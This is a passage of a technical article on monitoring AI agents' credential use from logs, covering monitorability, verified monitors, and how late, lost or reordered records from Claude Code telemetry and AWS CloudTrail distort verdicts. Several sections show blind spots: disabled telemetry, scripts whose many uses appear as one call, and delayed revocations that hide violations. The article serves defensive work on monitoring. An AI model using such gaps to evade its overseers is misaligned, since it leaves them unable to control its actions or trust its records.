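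These prompt verdicts are computable for linear temporal logic, which has no time bounds, but even there the automaton that gives them can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula. With variables, the problem becomes undecidable again. In their survey of the MonPoly tools, Basin and colleagues point out that a rule "always φ" is violated on every trace exactly when it is unsatisfiable, and no program can decide satisfiability for MFOTL. Their monitors therefore never output verdicts for positions beyond the part of the trace they have read. The monitor for out-of-order streams is designed for a weaker property, "observational" completeness, which requires only the verdicts that follow from evaluating the formula part by part.

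### Which rules can a finite trace settle?

For some rules, no monitor can ever reach a definite verdict, however much computing power it has. The standard example is "Every request is eventually followed by a grant." After any finite trace, a monitor can't be certain of a violation, because a grant may still arrive for each open request, or of compliance, because a new request may arrive and never receive a grant.

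Monitorability is the question of which verdicts a finite trace can justify. Amara and colleagues call a formula violation-monitorable if some monitor is sound and violation-complete for it, and satisfaction-monitorable if some monitor is sound and satisfaction-complete. Four rules about releasing a credential show the possible combinations:

| Rule | A finite trace can refute it | A finite trace can confirm it |
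|---|---|---|
| At some time, a release happens | no | yes |
| A release happens within the first ten seconds | yes | yes |
| Every use is followed by a release within ten seconds (Rule 3) | yes | no |
| Every use is eventually followed by a release | no | no |

Amara and colleagues give a test that depends only on how a formula is written. The formula is first rewritten using only "not", "and" and "until", so that "always φ" becomes "not eventually not φ". The test then ignores every "until" with an upper time bound. If each remaining "until" is under an odd number of negations, every trace that breaks the formula has a finite prefix that refutes it. If each is under an even number, every trace that obeys the formula has a finite prefix that confirms it. If no "until" remains, both are true. In Rule 3, only the outer "always" has no bound, and it becomes one "until" under one negation, so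 the rule is refutable.

The test is a sufficient but not necessary condition for a formula to have a sound and complete monitor. For example, "always (p and eventually not p)" fails the test because it has one unbounded "until" under one negation and another under two, but a monitor that immediately outputs "violated" is sound and complete for it.

The test also covers only future operators, so it doesn't apply to Rules 1 and 2. These are still refutable, because everything that makes a use a violation has happened by the time of the use and is therefore in the finite trace.

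So a finite trace can refute each of the three rules but can't confirm any of them, because another use might always follow. This is a statement about the whole "always" formula. For a single use, both verdicts are possible:

| | Verdict on one use | First refutation of the whole rule in the example log | Confirmation of the whole rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | final at the use | at 112.5 | never |
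| Rule 2 | final at the use | at 109 | never |
| Rule 3 | "satisfied" at the release, "violated" once more than ten seconds have passed | just after 117 | never |

A monitor that gives only one verdict for the whole formula is of little use after the first violation. Under Rule 2, its verdict would be "violated" from 109 on, whatever the agent did next. MonPoly checks the formula at each position, so it also reports the use at 112.5. A log without reported violations shows only that every use whose verdict is already due has complied with the rule.

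An auditor can get a final "satisfied" only if the rule covers a limited period. If Rule 3 applied only to uses in the first hour of a session, every operator would have an upper bound, and the monitor could confirm that the rule was satisfied no later than ten seconds after that hour ended.

Definitions of monitorability differ in how much they require. Grosen and colleagues call a property strongly monitorable if every finite trace has some continuation that leads to a definite verdict. Amara and colleagues require a monitor to catch all violating traces or to confirm all compliant ones. The difference matters for a rule such as "every use is followed within ten seconds by a release, and that release is eventually followed by an audit". A use with no release within ten seconds proves a violation, and such a use could always come next, so the rule is strongly monitorable. But if the release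 comes on time and the audit never does, no monitor can report the violation, so the rule isn't monitorable under Amara and colleagues' definition. Adding a deadline for the audit would make this violation detectable. Amara and colleagues' definition is more useful for a safeguard, because someone who receives no violation reports needs to know which violations the monitor would have missed.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

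All of this assumes a correct monitor, but an actual program may contain mistakes. Basin and colleagues report finding and fixing various errors in MonPoly's code over the years. They note that proofs on paper usually concern idealised pseudocode, and that both the proof and the translation of the pseudocode into a program can be wrong.

Amara and colleagues corrected a definition from an earlier version of their work, which rewrote "not (φ until ψ)" in a way that is valid only without time bounds. For example, take "(a or b) until[1,2] b" on a trace that starts with c at time 0 and b at time 1. The formula is false because neither a nor b is true at time 0, but the rewritten negation is also false.

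Basin and colleagues, frustrated with repeated repairs to MonPoly, built VeriMon using Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They defined the syntax and meaning of MFOTL, wrote a simplified version of MonPoly's algorithm, and stated what it means for the algorithm to be correct. They then defined invariants, which are conditions on the monitor's stored data. For the window of Rule 1, a suitable invariant would be that the table contains exactly the credentials approved in the last ten seconds, each with its latest approval time. Isabelle checked that every step of the monitor preserves the invariants, and that the invariants imply that the output agrees with the meaning of the formula. It then generated an executable OCaml program from the verified definitions.

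The proof doesn't cover VeriMon's user interface or its programs for reading formulas and logs, which are unverified and come from MonPoly. If the log reader misread a timestamp, the verified algorithm would correctly evaluate the wrong log. The formal definition of MFOTL could also contain a mistake, which only people can find, by comparing the definition with what they intended. Basin and colleagues were working on both problems when they wrote their survey.

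Basin and colleagues ran VeriMon and the older MonPoly on random inputs and compared the results, which exposed several previously unknown errors in MonPoly. Checking other monitors may be VeriMon's most practical use, since it is often slower than the unverified tools. An operator can run a fast monitor on live agents and recheck its verdicts with VeriMon afterwards.

Heinzl and Nissl describe how WhyMon, another monitor for MFOTL, explains each verdict with a proof tree, which a separate, formally verified checker then certifies. For the violation of Rule 2 at 109, the explanation has to show that a use happened at 109, that the only approval in the previous ten seconds was at 100, and that a revocation followed at 108. The recipient has to trust the checker and the log, but not the monitor.

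### Four levels of guarantee

Heinzl and Nissl distinguish four things that people can mean when they call an intrusion detector formally correct. The distinctions apply directly to Rule 2:

| Level | Question | For the use at 109 under Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Is it exactly defined what counts as a violation? | The formula settles, for example, whether a revocation at the same position as the use counts |
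| Evaluation | Does the algorithm compute what the definition requires? | VeriMon's proof establishes this |
| Certificate | Can someone check this one result independently? | WhyMon's proof tree allows it |
| Correspondence | Under what assumptions does the result describe what really happened? | The log must contain every relevant approval and revocation, in the right order and with the right times |

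A guarantee at one level doesn't carry over to another. Heinzl and Nissl stress that theorems about evaluation hold only if the input meets the theorems' assumptions. MFOTL's definition requires that timestamps never decrease, and it assumes that the logged events are the ones that happened. Three changes to the revocation record show what follows if these assumptions fail.

First, suppose the record arrives at 111 with its correct event time of 108. The monitor then receives the times 100, 107, 109, 108. This sequence isn't a trace, so the theorem doesn't apply and the program's output isn't proven correct.

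If the record never arrives, the remaining five records still form a valid trace, so the theorem applies. VeriMon's verdict that the use at 109 satisfies Rule 2 would be correct for this log, but false about the agent's actual behavior, because the agent used a revoked credential.

The result is the same if the logging software replaces the event time with the arrival time, giving the revocation a timestamp of 111. The records are in order and the proof applies, but the verdict is wrong. In both cases, a proof tree for "satisfied" would also pass WhyMon's checker, because the checker compares the tree with the same faulty log.

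A program can detect the first problem by comparing neighbouring timestamps. It can't detect the other two from the log alone, because even forged timestamps can be consistent.

Heinzl and Nissl trace part of the problem to confusing "the log contains no such event" with "no such event happened". The verdict that a use satisfies Rule 2 depends on the second statement, but the log supports only the first, so the operator has to assume that the log is complete. They recommend stating such assumptions for particular kinds of event and particular periods. Here, that would be "the log contains every revocation of k between 100 and 109".

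Technical measures can support only part of this assumption. Tamper-evident logging can reveal that someone altered a record after it was stored, if the logging mechanism is trustworthy, but it doesn't help with a revocation that was lost before storage. Heinzl and Nissl examined 52 papers on detectors that work from records of activity on a computer, and none specified when its conclusions would remain valid if records were late or missing.

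## Why do agent records arrive late, and which verdicts does that spoil?

Different programs often log approvals, tool calls and revocations, and each program sends its records by its own route. For example, the software that runs the agent may log an approval, while the cloud service that issued the credential logs the credential's revocation. Two widely used channels, Claude Code's event export and AWS CloudTrail, show how far apart such records can arrive.

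### From Claude Code to the monitor

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can export its action log through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting logs and measurements from software. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Monitoring*, Claude Code logs a `tool_decision` event when a user, a setting or a script accepts or rejects a call, and a `tool_result` event when a tool finishes running. A rejected call has a decision but no result. Both events carry a timestamp and the call's identifier, so a monitor can match a result with the decision that allowed it.

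By default, Claude Code sends its log events every five seconds, which can reorder records from two processes. Suppose one process exports at 100 and 105 seconds, and another at 102 and 107. The first logs an approval at 100.5 and sends it at 105, while the second logs a use at 101.5 and sends it at 102. The monitor receives the use three seconds before the approval, even if the network adds no delay.

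Every event also has a sequence number, but it can't restore the order across processes because each process counts from zero. It isn't reliable within one session either. A resumed session keeps its identifier but takes its numbers from the new process, so a later event can have a lower number than an earlier one. Anthropic recommends sorting a session's events by timestamp and using the sequence number only for ties. Ties matter under Rule 2, where the verdict depends on the order of a revocation and a use with equal timestamps.

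Choosing which event should count as approve(k) is harder. A user can answer a permission prompt with a lasting "yes" that covers later calls. In interactive sessions, Claude Code marks only the original answer as the user's decision and attributes later calls to the configuration. In non-interactive sessions, it gives later calls the same mark as the original answer. A monitor that treats this mark as an approval would then record a new approval at every call, and Rule 1 would pass even if the user had last answered a prompt an hour before.

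OpenTelemetry's *Logs Data Model* defines two time fields for each record. `Timestamp` is when the event occurred according to the source's clock, and it may be missing. `ObservedTimestamp` is when the collection system observed the event, which is usually not the arrival time. When OpenTelemetry's own library generates an event, it typically sets both fields to the same value. An approval that then spends 9.6 seconds in transit still has two equal times, so a monitor has to record the arrival time itself to measure lateness.

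Many log formats store only one timestamp per record. For these, OpenTelemetry recommends using `Timestamp` if it is present and `ObservedTimestamp` otherwise. This is sensible for display, but it can mix event times and observation times in the same column, with nothing to tell them apart.

### From AWS CloudTrail to the monitor

CloudTrail records activity in accounts at the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS). If k gives access to something in such an account, CloudTrail can supply records of k's use and revocation that don't depend on the agent's own software.

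These records arrive much more slowly. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives an average delivery time of about five minutes after a call but doesn't guarantee it. Tracebit, a security company, investigated the delay using the timestamps in delivered events and found AWS's figure accurate. Some records can arrive much later than the average. If the storage location is unreachable, CloudTrail keeps trying to deliver the log files for 30 days, so an operator who wants L to cover this case would have to set it to several weeks.

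An event's position within a file doesn't show when it happened either, since events "don't appear in any specific order", according to AWS's *CloudTrail concepts*. Each event has a timestamp, which AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* defines as the time the request was completed. CloudTrail can also add information to an event after logging it. According to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for Insights events for event data stores*, an addendum field then gives the reason for the delay or the missing information.

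Suppose the approvals and uses of k reach the monitor through Claude Code's export within seconds, while revocations come through CloudTrail. A revocation can affect verdicts under Rule 2 for at most ten seconds, because after that the earlier approval has expired. If the revocation record takes five minutes to arrive, a monitor that works in arrival order has already judged every use that the revocation could have affected. It will miss almost every violation that consists of using a revoked credential, so Rule 2 will give nearly the same verdicts as Rule 1 while taking more computation.

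### Long, parallel and repeated calls

Some records are late because the action they describe takes time. Claude Code logs a tool result only when the tool finishes. Suppose a user approves a call at time 100, and the call starts at 100.5 and runs for 12 seconds. The result is timestamped 112.5, so a monitor that treats the timestamp as the time of use reports a violation of Rule 1. The result event also contains the running time, which the monitor can subtract to get the correct start time of 100.5.

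Whoever writes the rule has to decide whether "use" means the start of the call, its end or everything in between. With a release at 116, this call satisfies Rule 3 if the ten seconds are counted from the call's end, but violates it if they are counted from the start. For Rule 2, a revocation at 105 falls between the call's start and end.

If the agent makes several calls in parallel, subtracting the running time from each timestamp can put the records out of order. Suppose one call runs from 107 to 115 and another from 109 to 110. Claude Code logs the shorter call first because it finishes first, so the records leave the source in timestamp order. After the subtraction, the monitor has a use at 109 followed by a use at 107.

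A retry can resend a log record or repeat the call itself, and the monitor should treat the two differently. A sender that receives no acknowledgement may send the same record again, so the monitor can get two copies of one event. A copy that directly follows the original changes no verdict under the three rules, but the single-use version of Rule 1 would count it as a second, unapproved use. A delayed copy of a revocation could cancel a newer approval. The monitor can discard copies of Claude Code's events by comparing call identifiers. But when an agent repeats a failed call, it uses the credential again, so the monitor should check both uses.

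### Records that nobody makes

Some events never produce a record, however long the monitor waits. By default, CloudTrail logs management events, such as changes to security settings, but not data events, which are operations on or inside a resource. If an agent uses k to read a stored file, the default log may show the permission change but not the read. AWS also classes activity on gateways and API-key providers in Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents, as data events, so an operator has to switch on logging for it explicitly.

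Claude Code exports nothing until someone turns telemetry on, and a developer can turn the log export off unless an administrator has locked the setting. The default events also leave out the arguments of tool calls, so they may not show which credential a call used. Claude Code doesn't pass its export settings to programs the agent starts, so a script that uses k fifty times may appear in the log as a single command-line call.

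Operators can write their own loggers as hooks, which are scripts that the agent software runs at set points, such as before a tool call. If an operator registers a logging hook only for successful calls, a call that presents k to a service and then fails leaves no record. Claude Code's own result event covers both outcomes and has a field that distinguishes them, but the process must survive until the call ends. Basin and colleagues, in their work on out-of-order streams, treat a component that crashes without recovering as message loss. A crash can erase any events still waiting for the next export, and the call in progress never gets a result.

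### The example log in order of arrival

Suppose the six records of the example log reach the monitor at these times:

| Arrival time | Record | Event time | Lateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107.1 | use(k) | 107 | 0.1 |
| 109.1 | use(k) | 109 | 0.1 |
| 109.6 | approve(k) | 100 | 9.6 |
| 112.6 | use(k) | 112.5 | 0.1 |
| 113.0 | revoke(k) | 108 | 5.0 |
| 121.1 | release(k) | 121 | 0.1 |

A monitor that requires increasing timestamps, such as Reelay, can't accept this input, because an event time of 100 follows one of 109. The simple queue program for Rule 1 doesn't check timestamp order, so it processes the records in the order they arrive. Its queue is empty when it processes the uses at 107 and 109, so it reports two violations. Both are false alarms, because the approval happened at 100 but hasn't reached the monitor yet. When the approval arrives, the program adds 100 to the queue but doesn't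 revise its earlier verdicts. At 112.5 it removes the approval, now 12.5 seconds old, and correctly reports a violation.

The result is worse if the logging software has replaced each event time with the arrival time, because every verdict under Rule 1 is then wrong. The first two uses still raise false alarms, and the third now wrongly passes, because an approval recorded at 109.6 is only three seconds older than a use recorded at 112.6.

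| Rule | Correct verdicts on the uses at 107, 109 and 112.5 | Arrival order, event times kept | Arrival times in place of event times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | satisfied, satisfied, violated | violated, violated, violated | violated, violated, satisfied |
| Rule 2 | satisfied, violated, violated | violated, violated, violated | violated, violated, satisfied |
| Rule 3 | violated, violated, satisfied | violated, violated, satisfied | violated, violated, satisfied |

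Under Rule 2, the verdict on the use at 109 is correct only by luck. The monitor reports a violation because it has not received the approval. The use is actually a violation because the approval was revoked, and the record of that revocation arrives almost four seconds after the verdict. If the approval had arrived promptly at 100.1 and the revocation had still been late, the monitor would have avoided the false alarm at 107 but missed the violation at 109.

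Rule 3 comes out right in both cases because the uses and the release are equally late. With arrival times, the gap between two events changes by the difference in their lateness:

apparent age of the approval = true age + lateness of the use − lateness of the approval

For the use at 112.5, the gap is 12.5 + 0.1 − 9.6 = 3 seconds. For the uses at 107 and 109, it is −2.5 and −0.5 seconds, so the approval appears to come after them. Delaying every record by the same amount, even an hour, would leave all these gaps unchanged.

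### Which late record does which damage

The example covers only some of the possible errors. The table below applies to a monitor that processes records on arrival and never revises a verdict. Errors marked with an asterisk occur only if arrival times have replaced event times.

| Rule | Late records that cause a false alarm | Late records that hide a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | an approval that arrives after the use it covers | an expired approval that looks recent* |
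| Rule 2 | an approval that arrives after the use it covers; a revocation that arrives after a newer approval and cancels it too | a revocation that arrives after the use it forbids; an approval that arrives after its own revocation and appears to renew the permission; an expired approval that looks recent* |
| Rule 3 | a release that arrives after the monitor has decided that time is up | a use that arrives so late that the gap before the release looks shorter* |

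It is easy to overlook the case where an approval arrives after its own revocation. Suppose the revocation made at 108 arrived at 108.1, and the approval made at 100 arrived at 108.8. The queue program would first empty its queue and then add the time 100. It would then pass the use at 109, even though it had received every relevant record before that use and every event time was correct.

A lost approval or release record causes a false alarm, and a lost revocation record hides a violation. Under all three rules, losing the record of a use hides any violation that use involved, because the monitor only gives verdicts on recorded uses. A security team will probably notice the false alarms, since someone has to investigate them, but missed violations produce no alert.

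### How much loss and reordering matter in practice

Kekatos, Bruto da Costa and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in network traffic in *Mine Locally, Verify Globally*. Their rules check for a matching event within a time window, as Rule 1 checks for an approval. They found that reordering could create false matches, though they had expected loss to be the main problem.

In one test, the researchers shifted every timestamp by a random amount and sorted the events again. With shifts of up to 16 seconds, the share of events with a match in a four-second window rose from 18 to 51 per cent. They also tested rules with a ten-second window on industrial network traffic with labelled attacks. With shifts of up to 120 seconds, one rule produced 8,522 more false alarms, an increase of about a third, and almost no additional detections. Another rule did better with shifted timestamps, detecting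 286 more attacks and raising 18 fewer false alarms.

In those security rules, a match raises an alarm, so a false match causes a false alarm. In Rule 1, a match means the monitor has found an approval, so the same distortion would hide violations, which is the more dangerous error for a safeguard.

Small shifts can create more false matches than very large ones. Kekatos and colleagues built a log in which every potential match lay just outside the window, like an approval that has recently expired. Shifts of up to one window length created false matches for about a quarter of the events, while enormous shifts created almost none because they scattered the events too widely. For Rule 1, this suggests that delays of around ten seconds may hide more violations than delays of an hour. However, the experiment moved events independently and in both directions, whereas real delays only make records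 later and often affect neighbouring records together.

They also tested two real message brokers, programs that store messages and pass them on. The brokers ran on one machine, with one sender on one connection and a message every four milliseconds. Delays varied by up to 27.9 milliseconds, but no message overtook another, so a channel can have variable delays and still keep messages in order. This is somewhat reassuring for an agent whose records all travel over one connection. The experiment didn't include several senders or a long-distance network, so it provides little evidence about approvals and revocations from separate services.

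Loss was the larger problem in this setup. A broker that could store only 500 messages received 2,000 before a monitor was connected. It kept the last 500 and discarded the rest without returning an error. Under a different setting, it rejected the excess messages and reported each one, so operators can choose whether such a loss is visible.

They then removed events from the network data in the same pattern, keeping one continuous quarter. The tested rules made only 23 to 51 per cent of their usual detections, compared with 98 to 99 per cent when the same number of events was removed at random. Random loss had little effect because each window contained many interchangeable events, any one of which was enough for a detection.

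An approval usually has no such substitutes. If each record is lost independently with probability p, and m approvals cover a use, the monitor loses all of them with probability pᵐ. With a ten per cent loss rate and a single approval, one legitimate use in ten would raise a false alarm. Two approvals would reduce that to one in a hundred if the losses were independent, but a full buffer would probably drop both, since they occurred within the same ten seconds.

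### Rules that survive an unreliable channel

Some rules are less vulnerable than others. Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister studied this in *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?* (2021), for linear temporal logic and other rules without time bounds. Their monitor has information about how the channel sometimes alters the sequence of events, but not about whether or where it has done so. They call a verdict trustworthy if reaching it on the altered sequence guarantees that it is correct for the original.

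The verdicts are "satisfied", "violated" and "unknown", as before. Their results for rules that can reach a definite verdict are:

| What the channel does | Which verdicts remain trustworthy |
|---|---|
| Loses events | "Satisfied", if adding events could never break the rule; "violated", if adding events could never repair it. No rule keeps all its verdicts. |
| Repeats events | All verdicts, unless the rule depends on how often an event occurs in a row |
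| Swaps neighbouring events | All verdicts, if the rule depends only on which events occur; otherwise none |
| Turns events into other events | None |

If a verdict is trustworthy when the channel makes one error of a given kind, it is also trustworthy after any number of errors of that kind, because the definition already covers an error at every position of every possible trace.

None of the three credential rules does well by this standard. When records can be lost, a reported violation isn't trustworthy because a missing approval might have satisfied Rule 1 or Rule 2, and a missing release might have satisfied Rule 3. The absence of a reported violation isn't trustworthy either. If the monitor knows only the order in which records arrived, no definite verdict on these rules is reliable when records can be reordered.

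A pure prohibition, such as "nobody may use k within ten seconds after its revocation", tolerates missing records better. If the monitor receives a revocation at 108 and a use at 109, and both times are correct, no missing record can undo the violation. The theorem covers only rules without time bounds, but the argument still applies because adding a lost record doesn't change the timestamps of the others. Missing records can therefore hide violations of this rule but can't cause false reports. The rule is stricter than Rule 2 because it also forbids a use after a new approval.

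Kauffman and colleagues compared their results with an earlier survey of rules that people had written for software. Of the common patterns that applied to a whole run, 37.2 per cent concerned only whether something happens, never happens or always holds. These can still be monitored when events are repeated or reordered, and some of their verdicts can be trusted when events are lost. Nearly all the others required one event to come before or after another, as the credential rules do. The article concludes that many of the most common properties can be monitored over unreliable channels, but rules of the "approval before use" kind can be monitored only when the fault is repeated events, the mildest of the four faults.

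These results are pessimistic partly because the monitor has so little information about how the channel corrupts records. Real corruption is usually more limited than one event turning into any other. A clock might run two seconds fast, for example. Kauffman and colleagues suggest describing a channel more precisely where possible, for instance if its protocol guarantees delivery of important messages. If an approval service guaranteed that its records arrived before the uses they covered, and the channel could lose only records of uses, every reported violation of Rule 1 would be real.

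Their model also leaves out timestamps, so when two events swap places, the original order is lost. An agent's records usually carry event times, and if those are correct, a monitor that receives the record of a use before the record of its approval can still work out which happened first.

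## Does it suffice to wait and sort?

If the event times are correct, the simplest remedy is to hold records back for a while, sort them by event time, and pass them to an ordinary monitor such as MonPoly. The monitor then receives the records in order and needs no changes. The difficulty is deciding when to stop waiting, since sorting achieves little if a record with an earlier event time can still arrive.

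### A buffer in front of the monitor

Stream-processing systems use watermarks to decide when to stop waiting. A watermark is a statement that no more records with event times up to a given point will arrive. *Watermarks in Stream Processing Systems* (Akidau, Begoli and colleagues, 2021) requires that a watermark never moves backwards, that every record arriving after it has a later event time, and that it eventually passes every point in time. In practice, the paper also accepts watermarks that sometimes break the second requirement, because many are only guesses.

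Basin, Gras and colleagues, in *Scalable Online Monitoring of Distributed Systems*, use watermarks to sort the input for MonPoly. Slightly simplified, their algorithm is:

```
state: a buffer of records, empty at the start
       mark[s], the latest watermark from source s, 0 at the start

when a record arrives:
    add it to the buffer

when source s sends a watermark w:
    mark[s] := w
    low := the smallest mark of any source
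    pass all records with event times up to low to the monitor,
        oldest first, and delete them from the buffer
```

The algorithm takes the minimum watermark because a record from the slowest source may belong before everything else in the buffer. Suppose the agent's software has sent the watermark 115 and the revocation service has sent 108. A revocation at 109 may still be on its way, so the buffer can pass on only the records up to 108. The buffer should also pass on the minimum itself, as a record containing only a time, so that the monitor can confirm a missing release under Rule 3.

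Sorting by time doesn't settle the order of records with equal timestamps. Basin and colleagues merge such records into one position and allow only rules whose verdicts don't depend on their order. Rule 1 as written doesn't qualify, because merging would make an approval count even if it came just after the use. They suggest rewriting "once[0,10] approve(k)" as "once[0,10] eventually[0,0] approve(k)", which explicitly accepts any approval with the same timestamp. In one of their own examples, they instead require the authorization to come at least one second earlier. Rules with "since", such as Rule 2, need more complicated changes.

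### Silent sources and heartbeats

If one source sends nothing, neither its mark nor the minimum advances. Johnson, Muthukrishnan and colleagues describe this problem in *A Heartbeat Mechanism and its Application in Gigascope*, where a network-monitoring system at AT&T merges traffic from a main internet link and its backup. The backup link carries almost no traffic, so the merge has to hold packets from the main link until it runs out of space or starts dropping them.

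Like the backup link, a revocation service may have nothing to report for weeks. The remedy is for it to send heartbeats, which are regular messages that contain a watermark but no event. If the service sends one every second, it puts the buffer at most about a second further behind. In Gigascope, heartbeats greatly reduced the memory that merging needed and used too little processor time to measure. A heartbeat must not overtake the records sent before it, or its watermark will be wrong. Apache Flink, the platform on which Basin and colleagues built their monitor, therefore sends watermarks through the same ordered channels as the data.

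Filters can also stall the buffer. Gigascope discards irrelevant packets early, and its designers found that this also discarded the evidence that time had passed. They changed the filter to save the timestamps of the packets it removed. A filter that keeps only approvals, uses, revocations and releases from an agent's log should do the same for the records it removes.

Apache Flink's *Generating Watermarks* describes another remedy, a timeout after which Flink leaves a silent source out of the minimum. This is risky for Rule 2 because Flink can't tell whether a silent revocation service has nothing to report or has lost its connection. If it has lost its connection, the other sources will advance the watermark past a revocation that hasn't arrived. Without the timeout, the verdicts would stop, and an operator would probably notice.

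### How long each verdict takes

If every record arrives at most L seconds after its event, all records with event times up to t have arrived by t + L. Rules 1 and 2 depend only on events up to the use, so the monitor can decide a use at time t by t + L. The ten-second window doesn't lengthen the wait because it lies in the past, and a rule about approvals in the last 24 hours would take no longer. Rule 3 depends on events up to t + 10, so its verdict comes by t + 10 + L. If watermarks arrive only every P seconds, each verdict can take up to P seconds more.

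In the example log, the approval at 100 has the greatest lateness, 9.6 seconds, so L = 10 is enough. If the watermark is always the current time minus ten seconds, the verdicts come at these times:

| Use at | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Time of both verdicts | Rule 3 | Time of verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 107 | satisfied | satisfied | 117 | violated | just after 127 |
| 109 | satisfied | violated | 119 | violated | just after 129 |
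| 112.5 | violated | violated | 122.5 | satisfied | 131 |

All nine verdicts are correct, whereas processing the same records on arrival produced false alarms under Rules 1 and 2. The last verdict under Rule 3 comes slightly before the limit of 132.5, because the release happened at 121 and the buffer passes it on ten seconds later.

Flink can also set the watermark to the highest event time received so far minus a fixed bound, without using the current time. With a bound of ten seconds, the third use raises this watermark to 102.5 when it arrives at 112.6, and the buffer passes on only the approval. The release arrives at 121.1 and raises the watermark to 111, so the monitor can decide the first two uses under Rules 1 and 2. The use at 112.5 has to wait for a record with an event time of at least 122.5, and this log has none.

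A watermark based on event times therefore suits a busy stream better than a quiet one. A watermark based on the current time keeps moving in quiet periods, but also during a network failure, however many records are stuck.

### A source without a bound

Suppose again that revocation records come through CloudTrail, typically five minutes late and with no guaranteed limit on the delay. The record of the revocation at 108 arrives at 408. With L = 10, the monitor wrongly reports at 119 that the use at 109 satisfies Rule 2, 289 seconds before that record arrives.

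A larger L helps only if the operator can accept later verdicts. With L set to 15 minutes, the verdict on the use at 109 comes at 1009 and is correct, though the record of the next revocation might take longer to arrive. Setting L to 30 days, to cover CloudTrail's delivery retries, would delay every verdict under Rule 2 by that long. If the operator accepts only guaranteed watermarks, CloudTrail can never supply one, so the minimum watermark never advances and the monitor gives no verdicts.

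Other public data streams also don't indicate how late a record may be. In *TimelyMon*, Reese, Silva and Traytel monitored Wikipedia's live stream of edits, which arrives slightly out of order and without watermarks to show how late an edit might be.

The slow source should not delay rules that don't need it. Akidau and colleagues list as a weakness of watermarks that one late record can hold up computations that don't depend on it. Rule 1 doesn't mention revocations, so it can have its own buffer, fed only by the sources of approvals and uses. Its verdicts then take ten seconds, while Rule 2's take 15 minutes.

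The wait also determines the size of the buffer. A record that arrives promptly stays in it for almost L seconds, so the buffer holds up to about the event rate times L. For agents that together produce 100 records a second, at one kilobyte each, this gives:

| L | Records in the buffer | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1,000 | 1 megabyte |
| 15 minutes | 90,000 | 90 megabytes |
| 30 days | 259 million | 259 gigabytes |

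The relevant rate is the rate during the busiest period of length L, not the long-term average. Sorting takes little computation, because with a search tree the work per record grows only with the logarithm of the buffer's size. Most of the buffered records come from the fast sources and have to wait for the slow one. Flink can pause a source that gets too far ahead, but the backlog then builds up at the source.

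### Promised and guessed watermarks

A source can guarantee a watermark if it has enough information about its own records. In one of Akidau and colleagues' examples, a fixed set of web servers writes events to a message broker, each in timestamp order, so no server will send an event older than its latest one. The smallest of the servers' latest timestamps, minus one unit in case the next event has the same time, is therefore a reliable watermark for the whole set. An approval service that writes its own log in order could provide the same guarantee.

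Many logs pass through several devices, stores and queues before they reach the monitor, which makes it hard to guarantee that every record will arrive within a set time. Operators then have to guess from past delays how long to wait. Akidau and colleagues found that a fixed waiting time works poorly, because it is too long when everything runs well and too short when something goes wrong. They had better results when they modelled recent delays statistically and set the waiting time at a chosen quantile. At the 99.9 per cent quantile, about one record in a thousand will still be late if delays continue as before.

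How the guess combines several sources matters just as much. *Federated Stream-Processing and Latency-Gated Response for Cross-Sector Threat Detection and Collaborative Containment* (2026), a design for sharing security data between sectors, computes the delay that 95 per cent of each source's recent records stayed within. It then sets the watermark by subtracting the mean of these delays from the current time. If the delays are one second for approvals and uses but 300 seconds for revocations, the mean is about 101 seconds. If revocations usually take close to five minutes, nearly all of them will then arrive after the watermark has passed their timestamps. Using the largest of the three delays would avoid this.

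No model of past delays protects against someone who delays a record on purpose. Heinzl and Nissl consider that an attacker may be able to delete or delay individual records. If an attacker held back one revocation for longer than the allowance, Rule 2 would give a "satisfied" verdict for a revoked credential.

### Records that arrive too late

When a record arrives after the watermark has passed its event time, the algorithm above would pass it on at the next watermark, behind records with later times. The monitor's input would no longer be a trace. The operator therefore has to choose what to do with such records, and the choice affects soundness. For the revocation that happens at 108 and arrives at 408, with L = 10, the options are:

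| Policy | Verdict on the use at 109 under Rule 2 | Effect on soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the record | "satisfied", permanently | The monitor has given a false verdict and never corrects it |
| Reopen the verdict | "satisfied" at 119, "violated" at 408 | The first verdict is false, but the monitor corrects it |
| Mark verdicts as provisional | "satisfied so far" at 119, "violated" at 408 | The monitor gives no false final verdict, but may never be able to give a final one |

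Apache Flink drops late records by default. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) notes that both Flink and Spark, another stream-processing system, produce incorrect results because of such drops. A dropped record has the same effect as a lost one. Akidau and colleagues add that the results can depend on the timing of the input. Two runs with identical events could therefore yield different verdicts because the network was slower in one, which is awkward for an audit. Akidau and colleagues advise operators to measure how much late data they drop. Flink can also send the dropped records to a separate output for examination.

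The monitor has to keep old records to reopen verdicts. Flink does this for a period that the operator chooses, called the allowed lateness, and drops records that arrive after it. A late approval or revocation can affect only uses in the ten seconds after it, and a late release only those in the ten seconds before it, so the monitor has little to recompute. But it must keep all the records for the whole period because a late record could require rechecking any part of it, so memory use again grows with the event rate times the length of the period.

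Whoever receives the verdicts must also be able to handle corrections. Akidau and colleagues point out that an alert often has to be a single, correct answer. If an operator suspends an agent because of a false alarm, a correction five minutes later doesn't undo the interruption.

Under the provisional policy, the monitor includes its assumption in the verdict, as in "the use at 109 satisfies Rule 2, provided that no further record from before 109 arrives". This verdict stays true whatever happens later. Heinzl and Nissl recommend that every system specify which results are final and which are provisional.

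They also explain which claims a late record can overturn. A record that only adds a true fact can't invalidate a conclusion that rests solely on what happened, but it can invalidate one that rests on something not having happened. Under Rules 1 and 3, a late record can therefore change "violated" to "satisfied" but not the reverse. Under Rule 2, it can do either.

### Sorting for a parallel monitor

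Basin and colleagues tested the approach by extending their Flink system, which divides a log among parallel monitors, to read several input streams at once. Up to 16 copies of MonPoly each receive a share of the events from all the streams through their own reorder buffer. The buffers are needed even if every source sends its records in order, because the parallel streams mix on the way to the monitors.

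Basin and colleagues used the Isabelle proof assistant to prove that the copies together give the same verdicts as a single monitor on the complete, sorted trace, regardless of how the events are divided among the sources or how the streams mix. The proof assumes that the watermarks are correct and keep advancing, and it does not limit how long a verdict may take.

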